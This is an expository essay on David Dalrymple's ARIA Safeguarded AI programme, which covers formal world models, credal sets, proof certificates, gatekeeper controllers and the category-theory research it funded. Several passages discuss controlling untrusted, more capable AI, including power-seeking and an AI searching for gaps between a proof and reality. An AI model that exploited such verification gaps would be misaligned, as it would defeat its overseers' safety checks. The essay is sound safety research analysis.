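# David Dalrymple's Safeguarded AI programme and its reliance on category theory

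## The Open Agency Architecture posts, 2022–23

David Dalrymple, known online as davidad, is an AI safety researcher who became a programme director at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government body that funds high-risk research. His £59 million programme there, Safeguarded AI, set out to use mathematical proof to check AI systems against formal models of the world before they are allowed to act. Dalrymple relied largely on category theory for the language of those models.

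Dalrymple had the idea before he took the job. He developed it between December 2022 and August 2023 in posts on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, two linked sites where AI safety researchers publish drafts and debate them in the comments. Readers need a good deal of technical vocabulary to follow the posts.

### The basic terms

A world model describes mathematically the possible states of the part of reality in which an AI acts, and how those states change. For an AI that controls the pressure in a tank at a chemical plant, the states would include pressures and valve positions. A specification is a formal statement of what must or must not happen in that model, usually a bound on the probability of harm, such as "the tank bursts within a year with probability at most 0.001". A proof certificate is evidence that the controller meets the specification, in a form that a small trusted program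 can check. Checking a certificate can be much easier than finding one, just as multiplying factors together is much easier than factoring a huge number. An untrusted AI can therefore search for the certificate, because the program will reject an invalid one.

A category consists of objects, arrows between them and a rule for composing arrows. An arrow from A to B and an arrow from B to C compose to give an arrow from A to C. The way a chain of arrows is grouped doesn't change the result, and every object has an identity arrow that leaves any arrow it is composed with unchanged. In a world model, the objects might be sets of states and the arrows processes that turn one into another. This structure is attractive because it is compositional, meaning that an engineer can work out how a whole system behaves from its parts and the way they join.

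Suppose the tank's relief valve fails in a given year with a probability somewhere between 0.01 and 0.03, and the engineers have no grounds for favouring any value in that range. Economists call uncertainty like this, with no probabilities attached to the possible values, Knightian uncertainty. A Bayesian with a uniform prior would reason as if the figure were 0.02, whereas a credal set keeps the whole range. A credal set is a convex set of probability distributions, so any mixture of two members is also a member (an equal mixture of 0.01 and 0.03 gives 0.02, which is in the set). A safety claim has to hold for every member, so the engineers can claim that the valve fails with probability at most 0.03, but not at most 0.02. If a failure costs £1 million, the plant has to plan for an expected loss of £30,000 a year.

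### The plan of December 2022

Dalrymple, writing as davidad, asked in *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI* (20 December 2022) how to build an AI system that could end the "acute risk period", the years in which somebody's AI might cause a global catastrophe, without adding a worse risk. His answer starts by dividing the system into three parts. One learns a world model from scientific data and elicits what people want, another plans against that model, and a third acts in real time. His precedent was MuZero, a game-playing program that plans inside a model it has learned, though its model was not trained to be readable by people.

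He divided the architecture into four components, which Kolly and Segerie, in *Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment* (April 2023), list as steps:

- Understand the problem. AI "modellers" draft the formal world model, and people review the drafts roughly as programmers review code. "Elicitors" help stakeholders write their wishes in the model's language. Some elicitors go looking for futures that satisfy the written wishes and that people would nonetheless hate.
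- Devise a plan. Reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward, searches for policies (rules for choosing actions) that do well in the model. A verified simulator hunts for ways each policy could go wrong, and a bargaining solver picks one that no stakeholder could improve on except at another's expense.
- Examine the solution. Stakeholders read reports on the chosen policy and on where the world is heading without it, then decide by something like a weighted vote whether to deploy.
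- Carry out the plan. A top-level policy works at a high level of abstraction and hands detailed jobs to narrow policies with very short time limits.

The name came from Eric Drexler, whose own post, *The Open Agency Model*, followed two months later, in February 2023. Drexler proposed replacing the single opaque agent with an organisation of AI systems, some of which would generate plans, others criticise them, and others carry out bounded tasks.

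Dalrymple's version is distinguished by its proof step. Before deployment, a model checker computes bounds on how often a policy could break the specification anywhere in the world model. Powerful AI may guide the search, for instance by suggesting which cases to split first, but a bad suggestion can only slow the search, not make the checker accept a false bound. Dalrymple argued that this avoids a weakness of studying a network by hand, because a checker works with the entire network and not only the parts that make sense to people.

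The architecture depends mainly on two hypotheses. The Scientific Sufficiency Hypothesis is that it is feasible to train a purely descriptive, infra-Bayesian world model (roughly, one built on credal sets) that specifies enough of the critical dynamics, accurately enough, to end the acute risk period. A collection of humans must also fully understand the model, in the way people understand existing science.

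The Deontic Sufficiency Hypothesis holds that there is a human-understandable set of features of finite trajectories in that model, each scored at zero or below, that meets two conditions. One can be reasonably confident that scores near zero imply a high probability of existential safety, and it is feasible, with high probability, to bring every score up to zero using scientifically accessible technology. Dalrymple was looking for a property much weaker than everything humanity would endorse on reflection but much stronger than "don't kill everyone". He hoped to find it in work by Andrew Critch and Scott Garrabrant on formalising the boundaries between a living thing and its surroundings. Kolly and Segerie report his example that such a property could prevent deaths from violence or pandemics, but probably not from cancer, which happens inside the boundary.

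He added a hypothesis that model checking could scale in time, and a thesis that designers can train agents to care only about a limited period. He wrote that if any of the four failed, the failure would be detectable before deployment, and the attempt would be "a flop rather than a catastrophe".

This argument is convincing for model checking, because the policy stays contained if nobody finds a certificate. It is much less clear for the other two hypotheses. A certificate applies only to the model, so a dangerous policy could receive a valid certificate if the world model leaves out an important mechanism or the specification leaves out some way people could die. Human review and adversarial elicitors might catch the omission, but that depends on how careful the reviewers are, and the proof does not help them.

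### The footnote on monads

Dalrymple's first argument for category theory is in a footnote to the December post. He noted that people had reinvented credal sets many times, each time with idiosyncratic features, and that category theory had purified the idea and connected it to existing model-checking algorithms. He wrote that convex sets of distributions had turned out to be "the canonical monad for composing non-deterministic and probabilistic choice".

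A monad, for this purpose, is a rule for chaining uncertain steps. In ordinary probability, a step takes a state to a distribution over next states. Two steps in a row give a distribution over distributions, which one flattens by averaging. Credal sets need a flattening rule too. Suppose a coin toss decides whether the plant installs valve A, which fails with probability 0.01 to 0.03, or valve B, which fails with probability 0.03 to 0.05. Averaging the two low ends and then the two high ends gives a single range of 0.02 to 0.04. The monad laws guarantee that flattening gives the same answer however one groups the steps in a long chain. A model assembled from thousands of separately written parts would almost certainly need that guarantee.

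This is a good argument for using one categorical structure to combine chance with ignorance, but it is no reason to write the chemistry or the economics of a world model in categorical terms.

The footnote also shows how much Dalrymple borrowed from Vanessa Kosoy, who later received one of the programme's awards. In her infra-Bayesianism, developed with Alexander Appel, an agent holds sets of probability distributions instead of a single one and judges an action by its expected score in the worst case. Her "crisp infradistributions" are credal sets, and Dalrymple mostly used "infra-Bayesian" to mean only that he was using such sets. He left aside her larger theory, infra-Bayesian physicalism, in which the agent must also locate itself within the world it models. He thought the theory was philosophically promising, but for a stopgap system he expected policies built on it to fail conservative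 safety tests, and he thought it was probably harder to compute than a fixed boundary between agent and world.

### Objections and replies

One commenter restated the plan as proving that a policy would put two strawberries on a plate, identical down to the cellular but not the molecular level, and do nothing else of note, with fairly high probability across a convex set of models. The commenter objected that finding such a policy roughly amounts to building and aligning an artificial general intelligence (AGI), and that any system capable of finding it would also put adversarial pressure on the theorem by searching for gaps between the proof and reality. The commenter also argued that if the method worked at all, there should be a toy example showing it. According to the commenter, Dalrymple agreed and said that such a demonstration was on his list.

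Dalrymple answered the first difficulty elsewhere in the thread. He accepted that some component would contain "enough AGI", but said it would sit in the planning step, where formal specifications would point it at the right target. This reply is coherent, but it depends on getting the specification right. Another objection in the thread was that people are bad at evaluating formal statements even a few hundred lines long, so they might as well rely directly on the informal judgement they would use to vet the specification.

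Dalrymple replied that informal judgement is itself buggy and inconsistent, and that societies have reduced harm by writing down increasingly formal bright lines as laws. He hoped that the right concepts would be shockingly compact. He also pointed to Google's codebase, which is several billion lines long, and said that at least three people had reviewed every line. The comparison is somewhat too favourable to the plan, because Google finds many of its errors by running the code, and nobody can find the errors in a definition of catastrophe that way.

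Dalrymple himself raised the objection that his plan avoids the central problem. He quoted Nate Soares, a prominent alignment researcher who had said something similar about Drexler's ideas, and largely conceded the point. If the central problem is to build a system to which humanity could happily defer forever, he wrote, then his plan was "a compromise" forced by short timelines and slow theoretical progress. A commenter objected that the central problem is the more modest one of building something that gains new understanding, as any impressive task requires, without killing anyone, and asked where the plan does this. Dalrymple answered that the world model would mostly consolidate existing science, and that the superhuman ingenuity would go into engineering, inside the planning step, where the checker can examine it.

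Dalrymple had once held another common objection, that no proof about a model can be a proof about the world. He now thought that good enough models were plausible, though quite likely only if they used credal sets (sets of probability distributions) to represent what they do not settle.

### The April 2023 explanation

Few readers could follow the December post, so Gabin Kolly and Charbel-Raphaël Segerie rewrote it after long discussions with Dalrymple, who proofread the result. Category theory, which the December post mentioned in a footnote, is central to their version. A world model has to hold competing theories at many scales, and the scientists who supply them work in different formalisms. Dalrymple wanted one framework to cover at least seven of these formalisms, including stochastic differential equations, discrete-time and continuous-time Markov chains, and probabilistic logic programming.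 Kolly and Segerie judged this framework, which they call a meta-ontology, to be the main bottleneck. They use the term to mean a setting that can express many modelling languages, as opposed to a fixed list of the things in the world.

One of the open problems they list is how much of the existing theory still holds when time is measured in non-negative fractions instead of whole numbers. In the whole-number case, the theory uses a category with a single object and one arrow for each whole number, where composing arrows means adding the numbers. A discrete-time Markov process is exactly a map that sends each arrow n to "run the process for n steps" and respects composition, so that three steps followed by two equal five. With fractions, half a second followed by half a second must equal one second, which begins to describe continuous time. The AI Objectives Institute's *Roadmap for a Collaborative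 Prototype of an Open Agency Architecture*, published in May 2023, listed the same problem as a bonus item because it matters for world models with a deeper account of physics but not for a minimal prototype.

Kolly and Segerie acknowledged that they knew of no infra-Bayesian simulation of any size, and reported Kosoy as saying that only three people fully understood her theory. That is hard to reconcile with a hypothesis that requires a collection of humans to understand the world model. Dalrymple thought the whole model would cost less than the Large Hadron Collider.

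Commenters on *Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment* doubted the estimate. The plan called for modelling "only" quantum chemistry and the levels above it. A commenter with years of practice in such simulations answered that simulating a cube one nanometre across can occupy hundreds of processor cores for days, and that simulation still cannot reliably predict whether a material will superconduct. Another asked whether the model would have to include every undiscovered software flaw to rule out an AI's exploiting one. A third suggested that it would not, because the checker could reject any action if it could not rule out such an exploit. Conservative verification usually works this way, but it may also reject most useful actions.

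The April roadmap scheduled a toy example, an "infra-Bayesian Super Mario", for the third quarter of 2023, but it did not appear. Someone who had studied under Kosoy for half a year could not tell what the phrase meant, and reported that Kosoy could not guess either. Reviewing the post about two years later, one of its authors said the complete lack of prototypes was the main reason for not recommending such designs more widely to policymakers. Another reviewer expected prototypes to fail and thought this was a reason to build them early. The same reviewer complained that most of the technical work had gone into mathematical foundations, through funding for logicians and category theorists. ARIA later invited prototypes in game environments.

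### The August 2023 list

In *A list of core AI safety problems* (26 August 2023), Dalrymple listed thirteen standard problems and gave an answer to each, now under the name Safeguarded AI. Much of it restates the architecture. The most developed addition concerns power-seeking, the tendency of almost any goal to reward acquiring more control. If a system's score rises with its probability of success, more power always helps a little, so he proposed capping the score at, say, 98 per cent. He also proposed lowering the score as the world departs from the course it would have taken without powerful AI. That penalty gives the system a new reason to force people to follow their predicted course. He argued that if the model uses credal sets to leave human behaviour largely open, the best way to limit the worst-case departure is to leave people alone. A commenter asked how he would define "departure"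 when any useful act has butterfly effects. Another participant replied, but admitted to not addressing the question directly.

In the list, which is also more specific about certificates, Dalrymple expected to need a new certificate language, designed to fit the modelling language, that would accept neural networks as steps in an argument while keeping the trusted checker small.

In the comments, a reader doubted that model checking could work even in principle, because the real world has far too many states and any simplification loses precision. Dalrymple pointed to interval abstractions, which group states together and give each transition a range of probabilities, like the valve's 0.01 to 0.03. The bounds stay valid however crude the grouping, but they may be too loose to justify releasing the policy. He did not expect existing methods to scale well, and said better ones would depend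 on a good compositional framework for world models. "I do think that is the hard part, actually!" he wrote, and he endorsed working on it first. Another reader worried that infra-Bayesianism and the theory of boundaries were unfinished and might stay so for too long. Dalrymple replied that this was basically correct, and put the chance of the whole plan working in time at about 30 per cent.

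## The 2024 programme and its case for category theory

In February 2024 ARIA published Dalrymple's programme thesis, which set out what the programme would attempt and why. He revised it as v1.1 later that year. *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024) kept the ambition of the forum posts but added the nearer goal of showing, in at least one narrow field, that an AI system with proven limits could beat existing operations on both performance and robustness. One candidate was balancing an electricity grid. ARIA's *Developing a 'Safeguarded AI' programme with guaranteed safety standards* (2024) put the cost of doing that for Britain at £7 billion in 2022/3, so a saving of 1 per cent would exceed the programme's four-year budget.

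### Why testing was not enough

Dalrymple began with two methods that AI companies use to check a model before release. In an evaluation, testers put a fixed set of questions to the model, sample its answers and estimate how often they are unsafe. In red-teaming, skilled people try to provoke the worst output they can. He granted that both bring incremental benefits. Both can reveal problems, but a clean result is weak evidence about prompts that nobody tried. Users also build deployed models into larger programs that call them repeatedly, which vastly increases the range of conditions testers would have to cover. Red-teaming also takes a lot of skilled human time.

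Dalrymple wanted a different kind of guarantee: for every starting condition in an infinite family of plausible ones, the probability of an unsafe outcome is at most some small figure. Unlike a test, a proof can cover an infinite family. This advantage is somewhat limited, because a proof doesn't cover conditions that people leave out of the family.

### The gatekeeper

Dalrymple's name for the safeguard was a gatekeeper, an AI-built system that lets another AI act only within verified limits. The workflow has four steps:

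1. AI models of roughly human-level ability talk to scientists and users, read papers and data, and propose changes to a world model and a safety specification. People audit every change.
2. A training loop similar to reinforcement learning turns a powerful AI model into a controller that is easy to verify.
3. Another AI searches for a proof certificate showing that the controller meets the specification.
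4. A proof checker, itself formally verified, accepts or rejects the certificate. The operators deploy the controller only if the checker accepts it.

The AI used in the second and third steps could be far more capable than any human. It makes sense to use the stronger AI there because a program can catch its mistakes, and to keep the weaker AI for work where only people can.

Dalrymple also allowed for checking during operation. In one design, a verifier must confirm before each action that a simple backup controller could still bring the system to safety afterwards. If the verifier fails to confirm this in time, the backup takes over, since the previous check has already established that it can bring the system to safety from that point.

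### Three technical areas

The programme had three technical areas, each meant to answer a particular doubt.

- TA1 Scaffolding would build the modelling language, the software and the user interfaces. The doubt was that real-world safety is impossible to define in formal terms.
- TA2 Machine Learning would train the AI assistants, the proof search and the controllers. Sceptics might accept that specifications are possible and still think that an AI that provably meets one could not compete economically. Dalrymple's answer was to be a controller that beat uncertified rivals in simulation.
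- TA3 Applications would put a safeguarded system into real use, against the doubt that businesses would simply buy mainstream AI instead.

Within the scaffolding area, TA1.1 Theory would supply the mathematics, TA1.2 Backend would implement it and TA1.3 Human-computer interface would make it usable. After early feedback, Dalrymple moved the first applications call from last place to second so that prospective users could state their needs sooner. He later revised *Safeguarded AI* (2024) to add TA1.4 Sociotechnical integration, on how groups should decide which risks to accept. The revision also loosened the standard of proof in the machine-learning area to allow estimates that are guaranteed to become correct only in the limit of unlimited computation, provided the method also searched for worst cases.

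The largest claim in the thesis concerned rivalry between AI developers. Dalrymple modelled two players who each choose between safeguarded and mainstream AI. He argued that both could rationally agree to take the safeguarded route if it took less than 15 years and yielded more than 5 per cent of the value of unconstrained AI in the meantime. The result depends on the numbers he chose. He treated accident and success as equally likely and defended this as the least confident assumption, which seems inconsistent with a programme founded on not reducing ignorance to a single probability.

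In May 2024 Dalrymple and sixteen co-authors, including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, published *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), which placed the programme in a wider family of approaches. The paper defines a guaranteed safe system as one with a world model, a safety specification and a verifier, and grades the options for each. Its scale for verifiers runs from no guarantee at level 0, through various kinds of testing, to a proof that people can read and check at level 10, and it counts only levels 8 to 10 as strong guarantees. It formally defines a world model as taking a state and an action and returning a set of probability distributions, so a world model can use credal sets. For writing such models, however, the paper relies mostly on probabilistic programming, in which a modeller describes a process as a program that makes random choices. It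 makes no case for category theory, so someone could accept everything in it and still reject ARIA's choice of mathematics.

### The argument for category theory

Dalrymple did not set out the case for that choice in one place in 2024. Assembled from the thesis and the documents around it, it has four premises:

1. Whether an AI system is safe depends on what happens in the world, so a proof of safety needs a mathematical model of the world.
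2. The world is too complicated for anyone to fix in advance the kinds of thing that such a model may contain.
3. Modellers therefore need a meta-ontology that can host differential equations, Markov processes, Petri nets (diagrams of tokens moving between places, often used for queues and chemical reactions) and probabilistic programs.
4. Category theory supplies the rules for joining models written in these different languages.

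Dalrymple rightly argued that a proof of physical safety requires a world model. A specification that mentions only an AI's inputs and outputs can express some useful properties, for example that a tiny change to an image must not change its label, but it cannot express that nobody gets hurt.

His support for the claim that no fixed ontology is adequate is weaker. He quoted Richard Sutton's essay *The Bitter Lesson*, which told AI researchers not to build in their own ways of thinking about the world, because "their complexity is endless". The quotation counts against the hand-written knowledge bases of early AI. But Sutton was recommending general methods of search and learning, and his warning partly applies to a language that mathematicians design so that people can audit it.

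The argument for a meta-ontology rests on the need to combine models from different fields. A lockdown changes the demand on a power grid, and a vaccine programme changes the course of an epidemic, but the specialists involved use different formalisms. Their models clearly need to be connected somehow, but Dalrymple did not show that this requires a single language rather than a set of interfaces that engineers build as needed.

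He mostly assumed the last premise. In the thesis, category theory appears by name as a label on a chart of methods, next to TA1.1 Theory. In *Programme Discussion Report*, an account of a March workshop, Dalrymple (2024) acknowledged this, describing a "conviction" that categorical ways of composing systems held "latent possibilities" for far more practical modelling languages. He based this partly on AI's rapid improvement at writing code and proofs, presumably because a language too laborious for people might suit a machine. A fuller reason came only in May 2026, when Nora Ammann observed in *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's second thesis, that Petri nets, circuits and the rest are all diagrams in the categorical sense.

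Dalrymple also dismissed existing tools in the March report, naming Modelica, a language in which engineers describe physical systems by equations, and DTDL, a format for describing "digital twins" of real equipment. He wrote that neither could adequately express or track changes to probabilistic models of real systems, let alone proofs about neural controllers. That is believable, since neither was designed for the job, but the serious competitor was probabilistic programming, which the report did not compare with category theory.

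Dalrymple compared his hopes for category theory with the history of databases. In 1970 Edgar Codd proposed storing data as relations, which are in effect tables, with a small algebra of operations on them. Every operation on tables yields another table, so users can build complicated queries from simple ones without knowing how the computer stores the data. SQL, the standard database language, grew out of this idea. Dalrymple thought that categorical algebra could do for uncertain models what Codd's algebra had done for data. The comparison shows what success would look like, but it is poor evidence that success was likely, because Codd already had his algebra when he made the proposal, while Dalrymple was asking people to find one.

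### What the language had to do

The thesis and the subsequent call for proposals set unusually wide technical demands, including one about the state space, the set of all states a system can be in. Dalrymple wanted to require only that it be σ-compact, meaning that a countable collection of compact pieces covers it. In ordinary space, a compact piece is closed and bounded. The number line is not compact, but it is σ-compact because the intervals from −1 to 1, from −2 to 2 and so on together cover it. Some infinite-dimensional spaces are σ-compact too. The condition suits the proofs he had in mind, which use logical argument to reduce a problem about an unbounded space to finitely many claims about compact pieces, then settle each claim numerically.

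The language also had to combine probability with nondeterminism (the Knightian uncertainty of the previous section) and partiality, the possibility that a process never returns a result. Modellers can represent partiality by letting probabilities add up to less than 1, where the shortfall is the chance of no result. Mathematicians already had a monad that handled all three, but it had the defect that the order of two unrelated steps could matter.

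For example, a model might include a fair coin toss and a call by someone about whom nothing is known. If the model puts the toss first, the call may depend on it, and the chance of a correct call could be anything from 0 to 1, whereas if the call comes first, the chance is exactly one half. When the toss and the call are unrelated, the answer should not depend on which one the modeller wrote down first. Dalrymple reported that by March the researchers around the programme had found a version for probability and nondeterminism in which the order makes no difference.

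For specifications, his example was a bound on harm compared with doing nothing:

P(someone comes to harm with the AI in control, and that person would not have come to harm had the AI done nothing) < 0.0001

The two halves use the same resolution of everything uncertain, so the weather and the equipment failures are identical in both. The model must therefore determine what would have happened otherwise, as well as the probability of each outcome. Under this strict rule, a controller that saves a thousand lives still fails if it has a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing somebody who would have lived. But the rule can also be very lax, depending on how people define the baseline. If "doing nothing" leaves a power grid with no controller at all, the baseline is a disaster, and almost any controller will pass.

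A certificate would typically establish that if a system starts in one condition, its probability of reaching another lies within a stated range. Researchers already had many ways to prove such claims. A barrier certificate is a function that is low at the starting states, high at every unsafe state and never rises as the system runs, so the system can never reach an unsafe state. A branch-and-bound certificate splits the possibilities into cases and bounds each one separately. Dalrymple wanted to unify as many kinds of certificate as possible so that an AI could use whichever worked. The call specified at least two kinds, with room to add more.

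Finally, the language needed version control, which programmers use to record every change to a piece of software, and it had to cover proofs as well. If a thousand households install solar panels, engineers should be able to update that part of the grid model and recheck only the affected parts of the certificate.

### Diagrams, double categories and spans

The March workshop, in Birmingham, was meant to turn these demands into research problems. Its main result takes three definitions to understand.

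In a string diagram, boxes represent processes and wires represent whatever passes between them. Connecting one box's output wire to another's input wire means that the second process follows the first, and placing boxes side by side means that the processes run in parallel. Mathematicians can calculate with these diagrams because precise rules determine when two of them describe the same process.

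A double category has objects, two kinds of arrow between them, and squares that relate the two kinds. In the approach discussed at the workshop, the objects are interfaces, such as the point where electricity demand enters a grid. One kind of arrow is a system that connects interfaces, and the other is a translation between interfaces, such as converting half-hourly demand into daily totals. A square can then record that a detailed model and a simplified one agree after translation. *Category Theorists in AI*, by the mathematician John Baez (2025), later listed ARIA-funded projects on both string diagrams and double categories.

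A span between A and B is an object S with one arrow to A and another to B. For example, S could be the set of all possible histories of a power grid, with one arrow sending each history to its demand curve and the other sending it to its record of outages. Composing this span with one for an epidemic model joins the two models by pairing each epidemic history with the grid histories that have the same demand curve.

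Dalrymple reported an "emerging consensus" that systems and specifications belong in two different double categories, and that both get their meaning from something like spans. A system corresponds to the histories it can produce, and a specification to the histories it permits. A certificate corresponds to an arrow from the system's span to the specification's span, which matches each history the system can produce with a permitted one that looks the same at the interfaces. If such an arrow exists, the system cannot visibly do anything forbidden. To handle probabilities, the spans would carry weights from a quantale, an ordered collection of values with a rule for combining them. At the workshop, it was still an open question whether any quantale could handle ranges of probability.

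The picture is elegant and gives "this system meets this specification" one meaning across many kinds of model. The consensus is weak evidence for choosing category theory, because Dalrymple had deliberately centred the guest list on applied category theorists, with a smaller number of people from verification, AI safety and machine learning.

### An epidemic and a power grid

An illustrative example, with invented figures, shows what a shared language would be for. Suppose epidemiologists prove from their model that electricity demand will stay below a certain limit all winter with probability at least 0.99. Grid engineers prove from theirs that, as long as demand stays below the limit, the probability of an outage is at most 0.001. An outage can happen only if demand crosses the limit or if the grid fails below it, so:

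P(outage) ≤ 0.01 + 0.001 = 0.011

The sum does not require the epidemic and the grid's faults to be independent. It does require several other things, and a shared language would have to let people state them and let a program check them:

- Both teams must mean the same thing by demand, over the same region and the same months. A half-hourly average can stay below the limit while a one-minute peak goes over it.
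- The engineers' bound must hold for every demand curve below the limit. If they proved it only on average, over normal winters, it may fail in a lockdown, when people use power at unusual times.
- The bound must also hold whatever else the epidemic does. If illness keeps repair crews at home, outages become likelier at the same level of demand, so staffing has to be part of the interface too.
- If outages affect the epidemic in turn, say by closing clinics, the two models form a loop and the proof needs a further step.

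The arithmetic is simple enough that two careful teams could check these conditions in a meeting. With thousands of models that people revise every week, only software could check them all, and it would need an exact definition of when two models are compatible. Spans provide one such definition, in which the shared object in the middle consists of the demand curve, staffing and anything else that passes between the models. The example supports the need for explicit interfaces much more strongly than it supports category theory in particular.

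### The April 2024 call

ARIA invited proposals for TA1.1 Theory on 11 April 2024 in its call *Safeguarded AI* (2024). It offered up to £3.5 million for the first year, expected to make 10 to 16 awards, and estimated a further £1.9 million for a second phase from September 2025 to September 2026. ARIA asked each applicant for just one "plausibly critical" subproblem, with success criteria precise enough to encode in a proof assistant, a program that checks mathematical proofs. In the second phase, a single lead author would combine the results into a dissertation-length definition of the languages.

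Most of the eleven themes that ARIA said it would welcome were categorical, including string diagrams, multiple-categorical structures (which include double categories) and categorical systems theory. The non-categorical themes included extensions of probabilistic programming, probabilistic temporal logics and imprecise probability. ARIA said it would also seriously consider proposals that differed from its own ideas, though it was unlikely to want any that conflicted with probabilistic or causal modelling.

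The offer was probably sincere, but the way ARIA planned to judge progress favoured teams that used category theory. Twice a year it would confidentially survey the funded researchers, known as Creators, and it would consider whether each team's results were useful to the others. Because most Creators worked in category theory, a team working outside it would have found it harder to score well.

The two phases together came to £5.4 million, less than a tenth of the programme's budget, but ARIA said it was starting with TA1.1 because "the bulk of our programme thesis" depended on whether this work gained traction. The backend would implement the new language, the machine-learning teams would train AI to use it, and the applications teams would write their models in it.

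## The 22 theory awards and what they produced

ARIA expected to make 10 to 16 awards under TA1.1 Theory but made 22. The table groups the projects by approach and gives their status in August 2026 according to ARIA's *Funded projects*.

| Approach | Lead | Institution | Subject | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Categorical systems theory and diagrams | Fabio Zanasi | University College London | String diagrams for probabilistic processes | Closed |
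| | David Corfield | Independent | Philosophical applied category theory | Active |
| | David Jaz Myers | Topos Research UK | Double categorical systems theory | Active |
| | Filippo Bonchi | Pisa | Monoidal coalgebraic metrics | Active |
| | Matteo Capucci | Independent | Doubly categorical logic of specifications | Active |
| | Jade Master, Zans Mihejevs | Glasgow Lab for AI Verification | Categorical programming | Closed |
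| | Amar Hadzihasanovic | Tallinn University of Technology | Multimodal Petri nets | Active |
| | Pawel Sobocinski | Tallinn University of Technology | String-diagrammatic probabilistic logic | Active |
| | Nicola Gambino | Manchester | Profunctors as a unified semantics | Active |
| Probability and imprecise probability | Ohad Kammar | Edinburgh | Core representation for safeguarded AI | Closed |
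| | Radu Calinescu | York | Stochastic modelling, verification and synthesis | Active |
| | Sam Staton | Oxford | Categorical probability | Active |
| Logics, types and concurrency | Ekaterina Komendantskaya, Robert Atkey | Southampton/Heriot-Watt; Strathclyde | Quantitative logic for verified machine learning | Active |
| | Nobuko Yoshida | Oxford | Probabilistic protocols | Closed |
| | Alexandra Silva | University College London and Cornell | Reasoning about randomised distributed systems | Closed |
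| | Alex Kavvos | Bristol | Event structures as world models | Active |
| | Vineet Rajani, Dominic Orchard | Kent | Modal types for probabilistic programs | Active |
| Certificates and verification of neural systems | Alessandro Abate | Oxford | Formal certification of AI agents | Active |
| | Mirco Giacobbe | Birmingham | Supermartingale certificates | Active |
| | Stefano Gogioso | Hashberg Ltd | Tensor contraction for verifying neural networks | Closed |
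| Learning theory and computational mechanics | Vanessa Kosoy | ALTER | Learning-theoretic AI safety | Closed |
| | Fernando Rosas | Sussex | Multi-scale world models | Active |

Nine of the 22 project titles name a categorical structure, so the portfolio was broader than category theory. This count probably understates category theory's share a little, since Kammar and Hadzihasanovic, for example, also work with categories. Seven of the nine projects were still active, compared with eight of the other thirteen, but that difference is too small to show that ARIA favoured category theory when it decided which projects to continue.

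ARIA gives no reasons for marking seven projects "closed", and the label does not mean that they failed. They may have ended with the first phase, since ARIA's call planned a smaller second phase after the first year. ARIA had already marked the same seven closed on an older version of its list, from before it renamed TA1 from Scaffolding to Tooling. It does not list the sum for each award. If it spent the £3.5 million set aside for the first year, the average award was about £160,000.

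### Chance and unknown choices

Staton's group worked on a problem in which the order of two unrelated steps, a coin toss and a call, changes the answer. The standard monad for credal sets lets a later choice depend on an earlier outcome. If the modeller writes the toss first, the call can depend on how the coin landed, so the chance of a match ranges from 0 to 1, even when the caller is blindfolded and the chance should be 1/2.

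Liell-Cock and Staton (2024), in *Compositional imprecise probability*, considered three rules that programmers would like to take for granted: two unrelated steps can swap places, a step can be deleted if nothing uses its result, and a step that begins both branches of an if-then-else can be moved in front of it. They proved that together these rules imply that two clearly different programs are equal.

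Both programs toss a fair coin and end in a colour. After heads, an unknown choice settles between red and green, and after tails an unknown choice settles between red and blue. In the first program the same unknown governs both branches. If it favours red with probability p, then:

P(red) = p, P(green) = P(blue) = (1 − p)/2

In the second program each branch has its own unknown, with probabilities p and q:

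P(red) = (p + q)/2, P(green) = (1 − p)/2, P(blue) = (1 − q)/2

With p = 0 and q = 1, the second program gives red and green half the time each and never gives blue. The first program can't do that, because it always gives green and blue with equal probability. The rules erase this difference once the choice has moved inside both branches, because nothing then shows whether the two copies refer to one unknown or two.

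The remedy is to name the unknowns, so that two branches share an unknown exactly when they use the same name. Mathematically, a program that uses a set of names is a function from true-or-false settings of those names to ordinary probability distributions. Allowing every probability distribution over the settings recovers the credal set. A *graded* monad, which is a monad that also keeps track of the names, defines how programs are joined. In the coin example, a blindfolded caller needs one name and matches with probability 1/2 in either order. For a caller who can see the coin, the modeller uses one name after heads and another after tails, so the probability of a match ranges from 0 to 1.

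Liell-Cock and Staton also proved that their bounds are never looser than those of the standard monad and are sometimes tighter. Suppose green earns £10 and blue costs £10. With one shared unknown, the expected gain is exactly zero, but an analysis that treats the unknowns as separate can only place it between −£5 and £5. Using that range, a safety check that allowed an expected loss of at most £1 would reject a system that met the limit. They also proved that the names add no unnecessary distinctions between programs, because any further equation between programs would either merge different credal sets or break the rules for composing programs.

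This is probably the result Dalrymple reported after the March 2024 workshop. The researchers acknowledge funding from Safeguarded AI and thank him and Kosoy for discussions at ARIA's workshops. But they first posted the paper in May 2024, a month after the call opened, so the main idea probably predates the award. The result is a success for the categorical approach, on the point where the original argument for that approach was strongest. However, it covers only programs without loops and finite sets of outcomes, well short of the infinite state spaces the call asked for.

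*Imprecise Probabilistic Programming, Precisely* (Liell-Cock and Staton, 2026) turns the theory into a working language called IMP, embedded in the programming language Haskell. In one example, a robot attempts two moves, each of which succeeds with a probability between 0.6 and 0.9. IMP calculates the result for all four combinations of the ranges' endpoints and gives a probability between 0.36 and 0.81 that the robot reaches its goal. If a programmer joins two parts that accidentally use the same name, the compiler rejects the program.

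The exact method's work doubles with each added unknown, so 20 unknowns mean more than a million combinations. Finding tight bounds is provably hard in general. Liell-Cock and Staton offer two methods that need less computation. Interval arithmetic takes one pass and never gives a false bound, but it can lose track of which unknowns are shared, which is the information the names were meant to preserve. In the green-and-blue example, it returns a range of −5 to 5 when the true answer is 0. The other method searches for the worst case by gradient descent. It can stop before finding it, so its answer could guide a search for a certificate but could not serve as one.

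### Joining stability proofs

A Lyapunov function is a kind of certificate that control engineers have used for decades. Take a system whose state x changes at a rate f(x, a), where a is an outside disturbance and x = 0 is the state where the system should rest. The function φ gives each state a number, which is zero at rest and positive everywhere else, rather like the energy of a pendulum. It certifies stability if:

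rate of change of φ ≤ α(a) − κ(φ)

Here α depends only on the disturbance and is zero when there is none, while κ rises from zero without limit. If φ is large and the disturbance is small, φ must fall. The system therefore stays near rest under small disturbances and returns to rest when they stop. Much of the method's appeal is that one can check this without solving the equations of motion. *Categorical Lyapunov Theory I* (Ames, Moeller and Tabuada, 2025) calls it the most powerful single method for checking the stability of nonlinear systems.

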